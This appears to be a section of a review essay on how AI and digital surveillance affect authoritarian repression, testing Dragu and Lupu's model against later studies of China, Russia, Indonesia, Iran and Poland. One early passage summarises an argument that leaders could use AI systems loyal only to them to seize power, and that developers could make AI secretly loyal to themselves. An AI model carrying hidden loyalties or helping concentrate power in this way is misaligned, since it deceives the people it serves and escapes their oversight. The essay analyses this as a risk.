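Some writers have moved toward the conclusion that AI would remove the need for loyal agents, though Dragu and Lupu do not claim this. Feldstein's *How Artificial Intelligence Is Reshaping Repression* (2019) gave an early account of how AI could strengthen authoritarian control. He described programs that search social media for signs of opposition, and a Malaysian police force that planned to compare images from officers' body cameras with a central database. Such tools can do work that once required many informants and analysts.

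Digital technologies could also make it harder for officers to disobey quietly. *Functionaries of Repression* (2025) argues that some officials have an opportunity to defy orders because they know better than their superiors which protests they can control. A policeman who recognizes a local activist can pretend not to, but this is harder if his camera identifies the activist and alerts headquarters.

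Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar made a much stronger claim in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). They argue that leaders have needed many people to cooperate with them to seize power, but that this could change if AI became able to do most of the work of an army or a civil service. A leader could then replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to the leader. They think that even established democracies would be at risk.

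In Dragu and Lupu's model, machines that carried out every order would lower the cost of repression. If officers carry out only half of the preventive effort that the ruler pays for, stopping the same share of groups takes twice as much paid effort, which costs four times as much in the worked example. At a technology level of 1, the government would then stop only 20 percent of groups instead of 50 percent, and its risk of downfall would rise from 0.25 to 0.64. Replacing the officers with such machines at the same price would bring the risk back to 0.25.

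This works for steady, predictable disobedience, but not for the sudden collective refusal in Dragu and Lupu's 2018 model, where obedience can fall from full to almost none when expectations change. The 2021 model also cannot represent a coup, because only the opposition can bring down the government. A ruler who replaced most of the security forces with technology might be safer from both, though even China is still far from doing this and relies on local officials and informants.

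The ruler would also depend on whoever built and ran the machines. Davidson and colleagues warn that developers could make AI systems secretly loyal to themselves. Ten engineers can also agree to turn on a ruler more easily than ten thousand officers, who must each guess what the others will do.

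## How later research has used and tested the claims

Some later authors cite *Digital Authoritarianism and the Future of Human Rights* only for the term "digital authoritarianism". Others rely on its findings without using its model, sometimes for countries the model does not cover. Steinberg, Loyle and Carugati, in *Domestic Digital Repression and Cyber Peace*, cite Dragu and Lupu once, to support the statement that digital repression is not limited to authoritarian states. That may well be true, but Dragu and Lupu modeled only an authoritarian government, so their article is weak support for it.

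A September 2021 article in The Conversation applies the findings to Indonesia's new "virtual police", who monitored social media and warned people whose posts broke the law on electronic information. Criminal cases against internet users had risen from 24 in 2019 to at least 84 in 2020. The article presents the rise in preventive repression as something Dragu and Lupu observed, but they derived it from the assumptions of a model. The model also leaves out elections. Indonesia's are competitive, so a president's party can lose one even if the police have stopped every protest.

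Cordell and Dukalskis (2025) address a similar question in the same journal in *Authoritarianism, Global Politics, and the Future of Human Rights*, but their abstract does not mention digital technology. They argue that human rights are threatened by the growing power of authoritarian states and by the United States' retreat from promoting those rights, which removes funding and support that once increased the consequences of violations. If they are right, the international efforts that Dragu and Lupu expected to become more important are weakening.

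The statistical studies closest to the model were designed to answer other questions and do not estimate its equations, but they are relevant to parts of it.

### Protest before and after 2010

In *Modelling temporal dynamics*, Kuznetsova and Tolbert extended Ruijgrok's comparison of countries to 2020. They counted anti-government demonstrations of at least 50 people in 151 countries from 1990 onwards and related the yearly number to the share of people online and, separately, to mobile phone subscriptions per 100 people. In non-democracies, growing internet access increased protest between 1990 and 2010 but had no detectable effect afterwards. Mobile subscriptions continued to have a small positive effect. The results were the same when they divided the period at 2009 or 2011 instead of 2010.

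Kuznetsova and Tolbert think governments learned to control the internet. Russia left it relatively free until 2012, then began to censor it more aggressively after protesters used Facebook to organize demonstrations in Moscow. In 2019 it passed a law intended to isolate Russians from foreign information online. This fits Dragu and Lupu's warning that governments can be slow to master a new tool.

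After 2010, wider internet access no longer predicted more protest, but it did not predict less protest either. This only loosely resembles the model's turning point, which concerns the government's risk of falling rather than the number of protests. Social media also spread rapidly in those years, so the timing alone does not establish that better censorship caused the change.

The years before 2010 are harder to reconcile with the model, in which better technology always makes early prevention more likely to succeed. If each protest represents a group that escaped prevention, protests should have become rarer as the internet spread, other things equal, but they became more common. Slow governments could plausibly explain this, but the model doesn't include them because it assumes each side already makes its best reply to the other. Alternatively, the number of protests may depend on how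 hard groups work after escaping as well as on how many escape. It could then rise and later fall, as the probability of downfall does in the worked example. Dragu and Lupu do not specify which of these quantities a protest count measures.

### Facial recognition and the weather

Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023), in *AI-tocracy*, studied how local police in China use facial recognition, which was Dragu and Lupu's example of a tool that helps only the government. They compared records of unrest with police contracts for facial recognition in each prefecture, the level of government below the province. Purchases rose after unrest, mostly in the following quarter. Police also bought more high-resolution cameras, and forces with more facial recognition later hired fewer officers and moved toward skilled desk jobs. These findings fit the prediction from Dragu and Lupu's model that a government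 represses more when it expects more dissent, if officials treat recent unrest as a warning of more to come.

It is harder to tell whether the purchases worked. Police buy facial recognition where they expect trouble, so prefectures with more of it may also have more unrest, even if the technology helps police reduce it. Beraja and colleagues used the weather, which affects whether people go out to protest and is outside police control. They identified the weather conditions in which unrest was more likely, then tested whether those conditions had a smaller effect where police had acquired more facial recognition by the previous quarter.

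If good protest weather adds ten incidents in a prefecture with little facial recognition but only six in a prefecture with a lot, the smaller increase suggests that police in the second prefecture have become better at controlling unrest. This can be true even if the second prefecture has more unrest overall because its people have more grievances.

Beraja and colleagues found that the weather had less effect on unrest in prefectures with more facial recognition. Although the weather varies by chance, the amount of facial recognition does not, so prefectures with more of it might also have had better police. The researchers checked for this and found that neither AI bought by government agencies other than the police nor a history of unrest weakened the effect of the weather. These checks make it more likely that facial recognition itself reduced unrest.

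This is good evidence that the technology strengthened control, but it does not separate prevention from reaction. Cameras may let police stop organizers before a march, or people may stay home because they expect the police to identify and arrest them afterwards. Beraja and colleagues do not think China's stability rests mainly on AI.

In the 2021 model, neither side controls the technology level t, but in China the government's spending on repression appears to have raised it. Later research found that two years after a company's first police contract in a prefecture with recent unrest, the company was producing about ten more software products than it otherwise would have, an increase of 48.6 percent. Some of these products were for commercial customers, and the company was also about three times as likely to begin exporting.

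### Why protest can rise under surveillance

In *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence*, Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues (2026), a group that includes researchers at PRIO, question the idea that technology has given autocrats decisive control, though they do not cite Dragu and Lupu. They point out that in China, the count of public dissent in the China Dissent Monitor database kept rising as digital control deepened. They also stress that the Communist Party still relies on neighborhood committees, local officials and community police stations.

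This is consistent with *AI-tocracy*. Beraja and colleagues compared places with more and less facial recognition, while Carrozza and colleagues describe a national trend and accept that surveillance may be suppressing some dissent. Local protest could be lower than it would have been without the technology, even as the national total rose.

For the same reason, protest counts alone cannot confirm or refute Proposition 3, which holds that organized opposition is less likely to emerge as technology improves, all else equal. Suppose 1,000 groups begin to organize one year and police stop 300 of them. Some years later, after an economic slump, 2,000 groups begin and police stop 1,000. The number that escape rises from 700 to 1,000, even though police now stop 50 percent of groups instead of 30 percent. A falling count would be just as hard to interpret, because people may have had fewer grievances.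 A researcher would need to know how many groups tried to organize, including those the police stopped before the public heard of them.

What people protest about also matters. Many of the Chinese protests concern unpaid wages, land seizures, pollution or local corruption. Workers demanding their pay outside a factory are not an organized opposition like Solidarity, so the government may have little reason to stop them early.

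The protests of November 2022 against COVID lockdowns are a more serious challenge to Proposition 3, since some participants criticized the national leadership directly. The protests spread to several cities, and within weeks the government announced its largest easing of restrictions. Carrozza and colleagues describe the movement as decentralized, so prevention may have stopped organizations but not a crowd that formed without one. If so, Proposition 3 could still hold, but it would be less useful for predicting threats to a government.

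Carrozza and colleagues think that AI may do more for governments that lack China's network of local officials and informants, because they can buy ready-made surveillance systems. The worked example fits this view. When technology helps only the government, raising its level from 0.5 to 2 lowers the risk of downfall from 0.44 to 0.11, while raising it from 2 to 4 lowers the risk only to 0.04. But several of the interested governments that Carrozza and colleagues name are democratic or semi-democratic, so the model applies to them only by analogy.

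### Can surveillance encourage dissent?

In Dragu and Lupu's model, more repression always discourages the opposition. In *State surveillance and collective dissent* (*American Journal of Political Science*), Nandong argues that surveillance can also encourage dissent. In Nandong's model, the government does not know how much people value the status quo, and it watches them partly to find out. Citizens expect a better-informed government to repress more, which can create a climate of fear. But they may also want its attention. If they share some public information, being watched gives them a chance to coordinate, and their activism can draw the government's attention to political and economic problems.

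In Nandong's model, coordination distorts what the government learns from citizens and lowers the repression they can expect. For example, residents near a polluting factory are more likely to complain on local social media if they know that officials read it. But if they all respond to the same news story, officials cannot easily tell how badly each person has been affected.

Nandong drops Dragu and Lupu's assumption that the government already knows what it faces, and lets citizens benefit from being seen by the government. The difference matters most for people who want a policy changed, because a group planning to overthrow the government has much less reason to welcome its attention.

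Evidence from communist Poland also suggests that surveillance does not simply reduce resistance. Hager and Krakowski (2022), in *Does State Repression Spark Protests?*, used formerly classified files to study communities exposed to secret police officers. These communities were more likely to organize protests but engaged in less sabotage. Dragu and Lupu's model cannot represent a shift from one form of resistance to another because it has a single measure of effort, p.

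The Polish study concerned physical surveillance, and digital surveillance may work differently. Xu (2023) concluded that digital surveillance in China suppresses political participation overall, and argued that it can expand rapidly without much resistance because it is unintrusive. People may resent an officer who visits their workplace more than software they never see. But Carrozza and colleagues suggest that automated censorship and surveillance that people know about can erode trust in the government, so digital control may come to seem intrusive once people encounter it every day.

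### False alarms and missed threats

Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, question how well prevention can work. A system that predicts who is dangerous needs a threshold for how suspicious someone must look before the police act. Lowering the threshold helps the police catch more opponents but also makes them bother more innocent people. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this trade-off "the autocrat's calibration dilemma".

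The problem is worse when opponents are rare. In one of their examples, a system that is 99 percent accurate scans a million people, of whom ten are real threats. It will probably flag all ten, but it will also wrongly flag 1 percent of everyone else, or about 10,000 people. Only about one in a thousand of the people it flags is a threat. The police can investigate everyone flagged, which takes time and creates resentment, or ignore most of the warnings.

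Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that better AI cannot remove this problem. They are right that some trade-off remains, but its size depends on accuracy. At 99.999 percent accuracy, the same system would wrongly flag about ten people, which a police force could easily handle. Their stronger reasons are that people change their behavior once they know what the system looks for, and that local officials manipulate the data to please their superiors. They also accept that AI is much better at finding a known suspect than at picking unknown opponents out of a population.

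The consequences of a false alarm also depend on what the police do. A person may never find out that the police read their messages, but family and friends will know about an arrest. Dragu and Lupu assume that more repression makes the police more likely to stop the group and does not otherwise affect the government's chances of survival. Anastasopoulos and Lian instead allow repression to create new opponents.

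This can make the government more or less safe, depending on the level of technology. Suppose that, in the worked example, anger at false arrests adds 0.2r to a group's chance of winning after it escapes. At a technology level of 1, repression stays at 0.5 and the risk of downfall rises from 0.25 to 0.30. At a level of 2, the government raises repression from 0.80 to 0.86, and its risk falls from 0.08 to about 0.07. Once prevention is easy enough, a government that has angered people may protect itself by stopping even more of them.

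Anastasopoulos and Lian also question whether people judge surveillance correctly. In a Nash equilibrium, the opposition knows how much repression to expect. But they argue that governments exaggerate what AI can do, so people censor themselves more than the actual system warrants. This "panopticon bluff", named after a prison design in which inmates never know whether a guard is watching, can stop working when people see the system fail. The chilling effect would then weaken suddenly, even though neither the technology nor the government's effort had changed.

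Their main example is China's health code system, which assigned people a green, yellow or red status during the pandemic and restricted the movement of those with a red code. They describe a cycle of "threshold whiplash", in which the government tightened control, provoked protest and then abruptly relaxed. But the system was designed to control a virus, not to predict dissent. In Henan in 2022, officials reportedly turned the codes of bank depositors red to stop them from traveling to a protest. Those red codes were deliberate preventive repression rather than false alarms, though they may have made people trust the system less.

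Iran is a better test of whether digital control reduces violence. The government installed AI-assisted street cameras to identify women who broke the dress code, but in January 2026 millions of people protested across all 31 provinces. According to Anastasopoulos and Lian, the government survived through extreme violence that may have killed more than thirty thousand people. One case cannot refute a claim about what happens when other things stay equal. But Dragu and Lupu's suggestion that better prevention could reduce killings depends on how many people the government kills when prevention fails, and one failure on this scale could kill more people than years of successful prevention would save.

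### Measuring what did not happen

Steinberg and colleagues ask how researchers can continue to measure repression if digital repression stops threats before anyone can observe them. Andirin and colleagues offer an answer in the October 2025 version of their paper, building on their result that protests under a highly preventive government tend to be surprises. If a publicly announced protest takes place, the government was probably willing to tolerate it.

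They applied this idea to security alerts from Crisis24, a risk management company that warns business travelers about coming disruption. For each country and month from 2010 to 2019, the main index is 0 if the alerts gave advance warning of a protest and 1 if they did not. The alerts omit many small protests, but they captured more than 89 percent of severe natural disasters, compared with 38 percent for the most similar open database. The index also tracked repression during periods of martial law and emergency, including cases where repression continued after the emergency formally ended.

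Andirin and colleagues then used changes in the world prices of countries' commodity exports to study what happens when a government has more money. Higher prices led to more prevention but not to more violence or arrests at protests. This is close to the version of Dragu and Lupu's model in which prevention becomes easier only for the government, except that the change comes from money instead of technology. They also found suggestive evidence that the effect was larger where the opposition was stronger. The same is true in the worked example, where the government's best choice is r = tp, so a given improvement in t raises repression more when the opposition's effort p is higher.

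Researchers must solve another problem before they can use the index to test the effect of technology. A month with no protest scores 1, whether the government prevented protest or nobody wanted to protest. Andirin and colleagues show that their main results do not simply reflect the absence of protest, but technology could distort the index in a different way. If organizers move from public posters to encrypted chats, fewer protests will appear in advance alerts, and the index will rise even if the government has done nothing new. An alternative index that adds search queries, news and social media usually improves only slightly on the main one.

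Titova, Canen and colleagues (2025), in *Revealed and Concealed Repression*, address the related problem that governments hide some of what they do. In their model, activists decide whether to organize, and the government decides whether to concede or repress them, and whether to conceal the repression. The public then judges from what it can see whether activists have organized and whether their success would be good for the country. Because these decisions depend on one another, the researchers can estimate total repression from visible repression and opinion surveys about the opposition. Their measure also allows for activists who never organize because they expect repression.

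Titova and colleagues estimated monthly repression in Russia from 2020 to 2025. Visible repression increased, as it did in the ratings by Freedom House and V-Dem. But estimated total repression was close to its maximum throughout, so visible repression alone greatly understated the total in 2020. The researchers infer that the Russian government may have concealed more of its repression in the earlier years, particularly before it invaded Ukraine.

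The estimate depends on Russians giving honest answers about the opposition, which is hard to count on in a country that imprisons critics. It also combines prevention with the punishment of activists who have already organized, so it does not measure preventive repression separately. Because the total barely changed, the Russian data are of little use for testing whether better technology increased it.
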